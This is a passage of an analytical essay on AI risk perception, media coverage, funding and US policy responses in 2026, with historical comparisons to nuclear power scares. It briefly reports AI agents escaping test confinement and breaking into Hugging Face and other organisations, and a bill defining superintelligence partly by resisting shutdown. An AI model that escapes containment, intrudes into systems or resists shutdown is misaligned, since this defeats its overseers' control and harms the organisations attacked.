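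Three groups of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text. One group read about AI as a catastrophic risk, another about its immediate harms and the third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ in what they read about and not in the quality of the writing.

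Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three measures: capability (how likely AI was to cause the outcome or be capable of causing it), likelihood (the chance of it happening within ten years) and impact (how significant it would be if it did). The table gives the effect of the catastrophic headlines on these ratings. The P value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, and Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it for the many hypotheses they tested.

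| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect of catastrophic headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks: capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Existential risks: capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Existential risks: capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Immediate risks: capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Immediate risks: capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
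| Immediate risks: capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Immediate risks: likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Immediate risks: likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate risks: impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Immediate risks: impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity for catastrophe by about a quarter of a point out of five. Six of the seven results for immediate risks are also positive, and the only one that clearly differs from zero is an increase. If worry about catastrophe had crowded out concern about present harms, most of the seven should be negative. In the first experiment, reading about catastrophe raised ratings of AI's capacity for immediate harm by almost two thirds as much as it raised ratings of its capacity for catastrophe.

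The exception is the drop of 0.42 in the perceived impact of immediate harms, which narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. A critic could fairly say that the drop is consistent with distraction, in which people still expect the harm but think it matters less beside extinction. The third experiment repeated the question with more people and found a small increase. The P value for that increase before adjustment (0.45) implies a margin of error of roughly 0.3 either way, which excludes a drop as large as 0.42. However, the third experiment also asked everyone to rate every statement, while the second gave each person one statement per category. The drop may have been a fluke, or may appear only when people judge a single harm on its own.

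In every group, participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, which fits the low rank of superintelligence among the 16 concerns in the Clearer Thinking study. They rated the impact of both kinds of harm about equally, which is odd if they took extinction literally, because nothing else on the list would kill everyone.

The paper's title is stronger than its results. Hoes and Gilardi repeat the title's claim without qualification in their introduction and discussion, but when summarizing their results they report no consistent evidence of systematic distraction. In University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes is also more careful, saying that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong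 post, goes further and treats the experiments as showing that the distraction claim is false. It does rightly point out, in the experiments' favour, that Hoes dismissed extinction as "sci-fi doom" when announcing the paper, so any bias of hers probably ran against the result.

The design also made crowding out hard to detect. Participants could rate every risk higher without lowering any other rating, whereas a newspaper has one front page and a legislator has limited hours. Reading about catastrophe also didn't cause participants to miss coverage of present harms. In a newspaper, a story about extinction may replace one about biased hiring software, so readers hear less about bias. Hoes and Gilardi also had participants rank risks and offered them a petition to sign, which would have come closer to a real choice, but they based their conclusion on the ratings. Finally, participants gave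 their ratings right after reading a few headlines in early 2024, so the ratings don't measure the effect of months of alarming news.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It accepts that the experiments are evidence against the idea that worry about extinction distracts individuals from present harms, but considers the questions about institutions, funding, expertise and regulators' attention still open.

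### What newspapers cover

News coverage gives the objection little support, at least up to late 2024. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries that reported at least one negative effect of AI. Economic risks such as job losses appeared in about 25% of them, deception and manipulation in 18.5%, privacy in 13.6% and discrimination in 13.0%. Existential risks appeared in 7.2%. Environmental damage was the present harm that got the least attention relative to these, appearing in 1.9% of articles.

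These figures are approximate. The researchers could not retrieve about three quarters of the articles they wanted because of paywalls and missing pages, and a language model did most of the sorting, with many errors. Counting articles also ignores prominence, so a front-page warning of extinction counts the same as a short item on privacy. The sample ends in October 2024, almost two years before the resignations and warnings of September 2026, when extinction must have taken up a larger share of coverage.

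A low share also doesn't rule out crowding out, because coverage of bias might have been even higher without the talk of extinction. Changes over time are more useful evidence. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) examined opinion pieces and other arguments in the Swedish public debate and found that emphasis on short-term risks grew after ChatGPT's release, while long-term risks hardly featured. The Swedish case shows that AI's arrival in the news can raise concern about present harms, but not what happens where talk of extinction is prominent.

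In the United States, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham and colleagues, 2025) found existential risks in 9.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8% from left-leaning ones. Misinformation appeared in 20.8% and 21.6% respectively, so the outlets that wrote more about extinction covered misinformation almost as often. They covered the environment less, in 0.7% of articles compared with 2.4%, but right-leaning editors probably had political reasons for that unrelated to extinction.

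### Money and research

A direct trade-off seems most likely in research budgets, because a grant can be spent only once. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) describes the pessimists' scenario, in which possible extinction dwarfs every other problem and must be prevented urgently. It says this thinking affects how resources are allocated. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argues that researchers should deal with more urgent harms first, especially now that they have less money.

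Some early grants suggest that worry about extinction does not crowd out worry about present harms. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, a few months after the open letters, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised over $200 million for work on AI's present harms. But foundations often plan grants many months ahead, so they may have decided on these before the alarm.

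Whether funding for extinction research reduces funding for research on bias depends on what the donors would otherwise have funded. A donor who wants to prevent human extinction might have funded work on pandemics instead, in which case research on bias loses nothing. But a government agency with a fixed budget for AI research may have less to spend on bias if it funds work on extinction, and a computer science department with one post to fill may have to choose between the two fields. Talented researchers also have limited time, whoever pays them.

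### What legislators discuss

The clearest example of crowding out in politics is probably the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, leaving one for everything from elections to discrimination. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle present harms. That division of labour is reasonable if those bodies do the work, but it gave present harms less time with the leaders at the summit.

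Unlike a two-day meeting, a law can grow to cover more subjects. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued the same week, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous capabilities. Alarm about future risks can even help people who want to regulate present harms. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) says that the Conservative MP Damian Collins cited the 2023 open letter in a debate on a data protection bill, arguing that companies should have to show that their systems are safe. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026) reports that existential fears came up alongside leaks of government data and AI-generated pornography at a congressional roundtable in April 2026.

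Until recently, few legislators discussed extinction enough to displace much discussion of present harms. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay by an advocate of stronger action on the risk, counts 40 current members of the US Congress (about one in thirteen) who have publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence, up from a handful in early 2023.

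Present harms may still get too little attention from government. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 enacted and proposed federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026. Security, robustness and governance failures got more coverage than most socioeconomic and environmental risks. That partly fits the critics' complaint, but the coverage did not clearly favor extinction risk. Security and robustness are everyday engineering problems as well as long-term ones, and a more speculative danger, many AI systems interacting in harmful ways, also got little coverage. The researchers caution that general laws, which their collection mostly excludes, may already protect people from some of the neglected harms.

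Optimism about AI may draw more of legislators' attention away from present harms than worry about extinction does. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She agrees with the critics that present harms got too little consideration, but she found that the three dominant ideas were that AI would bring tremendous benefits, that nobody could stop it and that America had to lead. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, yet he dismissed a pause as something that wouldn't happen. Leach was looking for ideas that favour the industry and didn't measure how long anyone spent on extinction, so she could have missed some of the distraction Kayser-Bril describes. But two of the six hearings were entirely about present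 concerns (journalism and election deepfakes).

The G7 group of rich democracies made a similar shift. Lawfare reports that its 2024 statements paired the risks of AI with the benefits, while the 2025 leaders' statement stressed opportunity and said much less about global risks. A government that shifts its focus to opportunity is less receptive to warnings about either bias or extinction, so both groups of campaigners may be losing attention for the same reason.

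## When does public worry turn into policy?

Most Americans want AI companies to be required to meet independent safety standards, but by early December 2026 Congress hadn't passed a law requiring this. Politicians can fairly safely ignore a majority when few of its members vote on the issue, and for most of the year hardly anyone ranked AI among their top issues.

### Where AI ranks

Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans how big the country's problems are. *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems* (Gracia and Shepard, 2026) reports Pew's April survey of 5,103 adults, in which 74% called the role of money in politics a very big problem, 73% said the same of the affordability of health care, and 66% of inflation. Unemployment and domestic terrorism tied for last at 36%. Pew didn't include AI among the 13 problems, so it has no rank.

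Senior congressional staff didn't expect AI to matter much either. That April, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked them to pick the three issues they thought would matter most to voters in the November midterm elections. Of those surveyed, 93% picked inflation and the cost of living, and 6% picked AI or data centres. A few weeks later, The Argument polled voters, and 6% put AI in their top two issues.

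Election-day polls seem to conflict on how much AI mattered to voters. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about 4 in 10 voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy, leaving roughly 3 in 10 for all other issues combined. Yet the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress.

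Both can be true, because a voter has only one most important issue but can have any number of major factors. Hartig (2026) reports in *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* that 84% of registered voters told Pew that autumn that the economy was very important to their vote. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, so a voter worried about her electricity bill and a voter worried about extinction would have given the same answer. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who wants much stronger regulation, guesses in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that AI was the fourth or fifth biggest reason for the swing against the Republicans. That would be a big rise since the spring, but the questions differ too much to measure it.

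Voters who did care about AI had trouble rewarding any politician for it. In July, 51% of adults told Pew Research Center they agreed with neither party on AI policy. A politician gains little from an issue if voters see no difference between the parties on it, even if most voters are worried about it.

### Why attention rises and falls

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle", with the environment as his main example. For years a problem worries only specialists. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people are enthusiastic about solving it quickly. Once they learn what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up, they become discouraged or bored, and another issue takes over. Downs thought that the agencies and programmes founded when concern peaks often outlive it, so even a short burst of concern can have lasting effects.

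He expected this cycle for problems that most people don't suffer from directly, that arise from arrangements benefiting a majority or a powerful minority, and that don't stay exciting. Advanced AI fits the first two conditions well but the third badly, since companies release systems with new abilities every few months.

The political scientist John Kingdon argued in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* that governments act when officials recognise a problem, someone has a workable proposal, and the political situation is favourable, all at the same time. He called such a moment a policy window. These windows often close before anyone can design a good law from scratch, so advocates keep proposals ready and wait for a problem that fits them.

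A focusing event can create an opportunity to change policy. Thomas Birkland, who studied the politics of disasters in the 1990s, defined it as a sudden and fairly rare event that does harm or suggests worse harm to come, and that the public and officials learn about at almost the same time. He found that the outcome depends heavily on whether an organised group is ready to use the opportunity.

Christopher Wlezien's 1995 thermostat model describes how public demand for more policy changes after governments act. It defines that demand as the amount of policy people want minus the amount they already have. If voters want regulation at 8 on a ten-point scale and the government provides 2, demand is 6. If a new law then raises the level to 5, demand falls to 3, although nobody has become less worried about the problem.

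Pew's figures on illegal immigration fit this model. In February 2025, soon after Donald Trump returned to office, 48% of adults called it a very big problem. By April 2026, after more than a year of his immigration policies, 38% did. The problem may also have shrunk, which would have lowered the figure even without a thermostatic response.

Party loyalty can produce a similar pattern. Gracia and Shepard report that the share of Republicans calling the federal deficit a very big problem fell from 71% in May 2024, under President Biden, to 62% in April 2026, under Trump, while the share of Democrats rose from 35% to 66%. Fear of AI was likewise more common among Trump voters under Biden and is more common among Harris voters under Trump. Some of what pollsters measure as fear of AI may be distrust of the people in charge of it.

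### From the July break-ins to the White House accord

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed an attack on its systems. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents, which it had meant to confine to a test, had probably carried out the attack. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. In late August, METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

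These events met most of Birkland's definition of a focusing event. They were sudden and suggested worse to come, but ordinary people hadn't felt any harm. The issue became personal in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned that AI could kill everyone. Anthropic's Dario Amodei then published an essay calling on the industry to control the pace of development, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, agreed.

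Senators reacted quickly. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on September 10 that members of both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. The senators involved were Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that, according to people who knew about the negotiations, Coxon's resignation was the bill's main motivation. The resignation seems to have influenced these senators more than years of polls showing that most Americans wanted regulation.

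Officials recognised a problem and several proposals already existed, which met Kingdon's first two conditions, but the third, favourable politics, was missing. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a Congress without a consensus and a president opposed to regulation. On September 16, two months after Hugging Face's disclosure, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the midterms had essentially gone.

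The White House responded with a voluntary accord, which Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed on September 29. It relies largely on measures such as internal and external safety auditors. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, an Associated Press story from early December, notes that Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry.

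In the thermostat model, an accord like this could be worse than no accord. If voters mistake it for regulation, their demand for a law falls even though the companies have no new legal duties. Whether this happened is unclear. AP-NORC's poll on the pace of AI ended the day before the signing.

That same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public. It defines superintelligence partly by abilities such as speeding up AI research, getting into secured systems without permission and continuing to run when a person tries to shut it down. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had arguably already shown that they could get into secured systems. The bill partly matched majority opinion. *Superintelligent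 AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% of 1,000 registered voters surveyed in late September opposed companies building superintelligence.

### What was already under way

Some of the legislation of 2026 came before the summer's alarm and so was not a response to it. On July 6, ten days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, Illinois's governor signed a law on auditing AI companies. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had introduced the FRONTIER Act in June. It would require developers to report incidents and submit to independent audits, and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

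California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic AI risk, in 2024. In September 2025 he signed a milder bill, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Scott Wiener, the state senator who introduced both bills, won a seat in Congress in November 2026.

| Action | When | Relation to the summer's incidents |
|---|---|---|
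| California's SB 53 signed | September 2025 | Before them |
| FRONTIER Act introduced | June 2026 | Before them |
| Illinois audit law signed | July 6, 2026 | Before Hugging Face's disclosure |
| Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune negotiate a bill | By September 10, 2026 | Coxon's resignation reportedly the main motive |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act introduced | September 2026 | After them; cause uncertain |
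| White House accord signed | September 29, 2026 | After the company heads' warnings |
| House AI safety caucus launched | November 2026 | After them; will respond to similar incidents |

The binding laws in this table all came before the incidents became public. The actions afterwards were negotiations, bills, a voluntary accord and a caucus. Alarm may still have had an effect, because laws take time and the scares of 2023 may have contributed to the older ones. But the most concrete protections came from legislators who had worked on them for months or years, while few voters were paying attention.

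### Congress after the elections

The elections on November 3 changed the political situation more than the incidents had. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democrats at 56 of the 100 seats in the new Senate and at least 259 in the House. It says voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate on AI.

That mandate has to get past a Senate filibuster and a possible presidential veto. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, the procedure by which a minority can block a vote, so the Democrats need four Republicans. If Trump vetoes the bill, overriding the veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, which means 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 votes, but that at today's level of concern it could win a veto-proof majority only if its supporters weakened it until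 it was hardly useful.

He suggests ways around the veto. Congress could pass measures popular enough to win a supermajority, such as protection for whistleblowers, or attach AI provisions to bills that a president can hardly refuse, such as the annual defence bill. Senators could block nominees, and committees could make company staff testify under oath. He considers it essential to slow the race to build more powerful systems, but none of these measures would do that.

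Others welcome the veto, including the Cato Institute, which favours limited government. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Cato expects the veto to stop heavy-handed proposals and leave room for narrow ones. It fears that a power to shut down dangerous models would also let an administration punish companies whose models produce content it dislikes, and it wants a clear threshold for intervention and a hearing before a judge. The worry is reasonable for emergency powers like those in the FRONTIER Act, and a frightened Congress would be more likely to overlook it.

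Bipartisan support was also under strain. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to leave stricter state laws in force and require audits of AI systems that help build new models. Lau and colleagues report that she might go ahead without Obernolte. Some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special House committee on AI because it would take over part of their work. Such disputes can use up most of a policy window even if no one in Congress has changed their mind about the danger.

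### Why data centres mobilise people

About as many Americans dislike data centres as worry about AI, but the dislike has had much more effect on policy. In May 2026, Gallup found that seven in ten opposed building a data centre in their area. On the eve of the elections, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) cited another poll that put opposition at 72%. It also cited an AP-NORC survey in which living costs ranked well ahead of AI as a concern. In November, voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres.

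People who live near a proposed data centre and people who fear extinction from AI differ at least as much in efficacy as in worry. The neighbours can see the site, ask what it will do to their water and electricity bills, and go to a meeting where someone has the power to refuse it. They are fairly few and each has a lot at stake, so they have good reason to organise. A person who fears extinction shares that danger with eight billion others, has nothing nearby to point to, and doesn't know whose decision to oppose.

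The issue also crosses party lines. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found large majorities against a local data centre in every Senate battleground, in cities, suburbs and rural areas. Most Republicans were opposed too, but they still voted mainly for Republicans. In Ohio, people who opposed local data centres backed the Democrat Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat (CBS News, 2026) after making data centres central to his campaign. That doesn't show that the issue won him votes, because Democrats were already more likely to oppose data centres.

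Congress responded within days. On November 9 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which would change federal permitting rules and protect electricity customers from costs that data centres create. The elections didn't produce the bill, since its sponsors had introduced it in September. No proposal on the safety of AI models had advanced as far.

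People who worry about advanced AI might hope to turn this local anger over data centres into support for their cause. That hope has some basis, since voters who oppose data centres tend to expect AI to do more harm than good. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan, campaigned against a local data centre and also called for a pause in AI development. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that Americans had become more concerned over the past year about AI's effect on the environment.

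But in CBS's earlier polling, opposition to data centres was largely about the environment and local resources. If the companies pay for their own power and build away from houses, they could resolve most of these complaints while developing AI just as fast. A data centre turned down by one county may also be built in the next. Governments can meet these specific demands and do nothing more, as they could with campaigns about jobs and children.

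### Had attention faded by December?

Nearly five months after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, Washington was still paying attention to AI, though its focus had shifted.

The spy scandal seems to have raised interest in regulating AI companies in general, though it could have pushed AI safety off the agenda. It also seems to have directed most of the immediate effort at chip sales to China. Leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. Focusing events influence which solutions people look for as well as how much attention they give a problem, and a spy scandal naturally leads to export controls.

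Safety still had supporters. More than two dozen House members from both parties had joined the new caucus, which plans to investigate AI malfunctions and advise Congress on how to respond. In early December, Sanders told the Senate that AI should count as a national emergency. A new group called Irreplaceable started a campaign, modelled on the 1980s nuclear freeze movement and costing at least a million dollars, to halt all frontier development. But the Associated Press found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law.

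This evidence is about politicians and campaigners. To know whether the public's attention had faded, we would need answers to the same salience question from before July, from September and from December, but pollsters asked different questions around the elections. Downs's cycle also usually takes years, so five months is too short to test it properly. The debate in December resembled his third stage, in which people start to argue about trade-offs: whether federal law should override state law, how much power to give the executive, and what a slowdown would do to competition with China.

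### Should anyone wait for an accident?

If break-ins and resignations move legislators more than polls do, people who want strict rules may be tempted to welcome the next accident. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne argue that humanity may need a lasting ban on advanced AI research to survive, and that the public is unlikely to support one without seeing the harm AI can do. In their view, preventing small accidents could therefore make extinction more likely, by removing the warnings that would have led to a ban. They propose "accident leveraging", using an accident or near miss to win the ban.

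In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to raise the chance of serious harm for the sake of a ban that might never come or might not be necessary. They also doubt that the strategy would work. The accident would have to be alarming enough to bring about a ban without doing irreparable damage. If an AI system kills a few people, the companies can call it a glitch and promise to fix it, while after an accident that nearly causes extinction, it may be too late to respond. There may also be no warning, because a dangerous system could behave well until it is powerful enough not to need to.

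Sterri and Skjelbred themselves propose using anger over job losses. If AI displaces workers quickly in many countries at once, they argue, labour movements could demand a global ban, and the companies couldn't dismiss mass unemployment as a glitch. They think slow displacement wouldn't have this effect, because governments could calm people with small concessions and workers might blame themselves for not retraining. The strategy might therefore mean letting automation speed up, or even helping to accelerate it. Sterri and Skjelbred admit that this could bring authoritarian governments to power, worsen international tensions and leave more skilled people willing to misuse AI. They also acknowledge that campaigners who had encouraged the job losses would lose credibility if workers found out.

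In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that leveraging accidents means working hard for a ban after one happens, not causing accidents or, in the morally relevant sense, allowing them. They think the labour strategy has a poor record. The Luddites failed to stop textile machinery, and labour unrest has usually delayed automation without ending it. New Jersey is a partial exception, since it still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol under a law inspired partly by worries about jobs. Unrest in Europe would also do little to change Chinese policy, and the more an economy depends on AI, the harder it becomes to give AI up.

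The distinction between using accidents and allowing them deals with the cruder form of the ethical objection, but a harder problem remains, which Cappelen and colleagues partly acknowledge in a footnote. Their strategy may still make accidents more likely if it diverts money and effort from preventing them to exploiting them. How serious this is depends on whether the same people would do both jobs. The engineers who secure test environments are mostly not the lawyers who draft legislation, so society can do a good deal of both.

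The fear that there would be no warning shots looks too strong, since there were several in the summer of 2026, although they don't show that the most dangerous systems would also give warning. Companies were trying to prevent these incidents, so nobody had to hold back on prevention to get a warning. But Sterri and Skjelbred seem to have been right that moderate accidents prompt moderate responses. The break-ins led to a voluntary accord and many draft bills, and the Sanders bill has little chance of surviving a veto.

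Wiblin recommends a form of accident leveraging that avoids most of the ethical problems. He expects that a law strong enough to slow the race will pass only after another shock at least as great as the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation, and he wants people to draft that law now, while they can think carefully. He predicts that after a severe incident the public will be furious, the typical legislator in the debate will know much less about AI, and hurting AI companies may become popular for its own sake. His approach is close to Kingdon's advice to have a proposal ready. It reduces the danger Nick Bostrom described, because a frightened Congress that already has a good bill is less likely to pass a bad one.

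An earlier forum post, *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, also calls scares an opportunity, but warns that overstating one's certainty could waste it. Its example is climate change, on which Americans split by party even as scientists came to agree. In Pew's April survey, 63% of Democrats and 14% of Republicans called climate change a very big problem. Worry about AI is far less partisan, and anyone hoping for 11 Republican votes in the Senate has a strong reason to keep it that way.

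### Does this support a middle level of worry?

None of these theories includes an ideal middle level of worry. Downs wrote about how long attention lasts, Kingdon about timing and preparation, and Wlezien about the gap between what people want and what they have. Sterri and Skjelbred come closest to arguing for a middle level when they say that a useful accident can be neither too small nor too large, but their point is about the size of the accident, not how worried people should be beforehand.

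The voting rules in Congress suggest that a middle level of concern could be the worst. In the illustrative model, each extra point of concern gives some protection, but a bill that needs 67 votes gives none if it gets 60. Suppose concern has no effect on a 10% risk until it reaches 7 out of 10, and from 7 up has the same effect as in the model. The loss is then 10 with no concern, 12.5 at a level of 5 and 4.7 at a level of 7. The loss is higher at 5 than with no concern because caution has downsides but doesn't yet reduce the risk.

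That example is too stark, because state laws, hearings and must-pass bills can produce partial results below the threshold. But it shows why moderate concern isn't automatically the prudent choice. In 2026 most Americans were already worried enough to support safety standards. The main obstacles were that they didn't rank AI near the top of their priorities, had no party they trusted with it and had no bill that could survive a veto. More fear would reliably remove only the first obstacle. It could also make a crude ban more popular, so the case for extra alarm is strongest when a good proposal is already available.

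## What do earlier scares show about too little and too much alarm?

Nobody can yet say whether people worry too much about AI, but some older scares are over. Writers on AI often bring up five: nuclear power, the swine flu of 1976, the Year 2000 computer problem, the first weeks of COVID-19, and the 1975 meeting on genetic engineering at Asilomar in California. For each, we can ask how alarmed the public was, what people did, what they spent or lost by doing it, and what would probably have happened otherwise. The last question is always the hardest, because nobody observed the alternative.

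### Nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released little radiation, and most later studies found no clear rise in illness. But in CBS News polls, approval of building more nuclear plants fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% the month after the accident. For about three decades, American utilities ordered no reactors that they later finished. Fear was only part of the reason. Orders had nearly stopped before the accident, as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected, so nobody can say how many reactors the alarm prevented.

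The Fukushima accident is a better test. In March 2011, a tsunami led to meltdowns at three Japanese reactors. Japan had shut down all its other reactors by May 2012. Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors in 2011 and the last three in April 2023. *How Energy Choices After Fukushima Impacted Human Health and the Environment* (Kharecha and Sato, 2019) calls antinuclear public attitudes a major factor in the shutdowns in both countries.

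When Japan halted nuclear power production, it replaced the lost electricity largely with fossil fuels. Its economy ministry estimated the extra fuel cost at about 3.6 trillion yen for 2013 alone. *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) reports that electricity became more expensive, so people heated their homes less and more of them died in very cold weather. Their 2019 working paper estimated at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities with 28% of Japan's population. Applied to the whole country, that rate gives about 4,600 deaths.

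*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* cites a projection of 130 eventual deaths from radiation after the Fukushima nuclear accident and an estimate of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation. It counts the evacuation deaths as part of the accident's toll. Some of them should arguably count as harm from too much alarm instead, since officials moved frail people out of hospitals and care homes to protect them from a radiation dose that might have harmed them less than the move did.

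*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) used hourly records from power plants to estimate what each plant would have produced had the reactors stayed open. It found that coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power, and that most of the phase-out's cost came from deaths due to air pollution.

| Estimate | What it covers | Deaths | Cost |
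|---|---|---|---|
| Neidell and colleagues, 2019 version | 21 Japanese cities, 2011–2014, higher electricity prices | At least 1,280 | Not given |
| Kharecha and Sato | Japan and Germany, 2011–2017, air pollution | 28,000 | Not given |
| Jarvis and colleagues, 2019 version | Germany, per year | About 1,100 | About $12 billion |
| Jarvis and colleagues, 2022 version | Germany, per year | Most of the cost | €3–8 billion |
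| WePlanet (2026) | Germany, air pollution | 24,000 | Not given |

These figures measure different things. In *Implications of energy and CO2 emission changes in Japan and Germany*, Kharecha and Sato asked how many deaths the two countries could have prevented by cutting fossil fuels instead of nuclear power. WePlanet, which campaigns for nuclear power, assumes that coal replaced almost all of Germany's lost nuclear output until 2023. Its figures imply about 30 deaths per terawatt-hour, which is reasonable for dirty coal but too high if imports replaced some of that output.

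Defenders of the German exit dispute that it increased coal use. Ramana and Delumeau (2020) point out that the coal plants Germany opened after 2011 were planned before Fukushima, and that utilities cancelled 21 others. The Conversation reports that coal use fell to a 60-year low in the year after the last reactors closed. Both points are true, but neither rules out that the exit increased coal use. Closing a reactor makes existing coal plants run for longer, regardless of when they were planned, and coal use can fall while remaining higher than it would have been with the reactors open. Comparing March 2023 with March 2024 also misses most of the phase-out, because nuclear power supplied only 5% of German electricity by the first of those dates.

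A better defence is that without the antinuclear movement, Germany might have kept its reactors but built far fewer wind farms. The movement also created the Green Party and pushed through the laws that subsidised wind and solar power. That makes the movement as a whole hard to judge, but it is a weaker defence of the 2011 decision, because the main subsidies were already eleven years old by then. The Japan Times (2023) reports that German emissions per person fell 21% from their 2010 level. They could have fallen further if Germany had phased out coal before nuclear power.

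Steffi Lemke, then Germany's environment minister, defended the nuclear exit mainly on other grounds. Lemke (2023) argues that three generations used the electricity and 30,000 generations will have to live with the waste. But Germany already had decades of waste to bury, and running existing reactors for another ten or fifteen years would only have added to it. The engineer Jan Emblemsvåg made a separate argument in 2024, that Germany should have built new reactors. In its *Critical response to the scientific article*, the German research institute Fraunhofer ISI objects that he ignores state funding of nuclear power, and stresses that reactors are expensive and slow to build. This is a strong objection to building new reactors, but it applies much less to running reactors that were already paid for.

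The remaining benefit of closing the 17 reactors is a lower risk of accidents, whose value can be roughly estimated. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years, with two accidents that released a great deal of radiation, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, 17 reactors would have such an accident about once in 440 years. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated that Fukushima would cost about €180 billion. Spread over 440 years, that is €0.4 billion a year, compared with €3–8 billion for the phase-out. Even if an accident cost four times as much, avoiding it would be worth less than the phase-out costs. Jarvis and colleagues similarly conclude that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the phase-out worthwhile.

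Germany therefore seems to have overreacted, and Japan seems to have done so in part. Fukushima had exposed serious faults in how Japan protected its reactors from tsunamis, so shutting them for inspection was sensible. Keeping nearly all of them shut for years was harder to justify.

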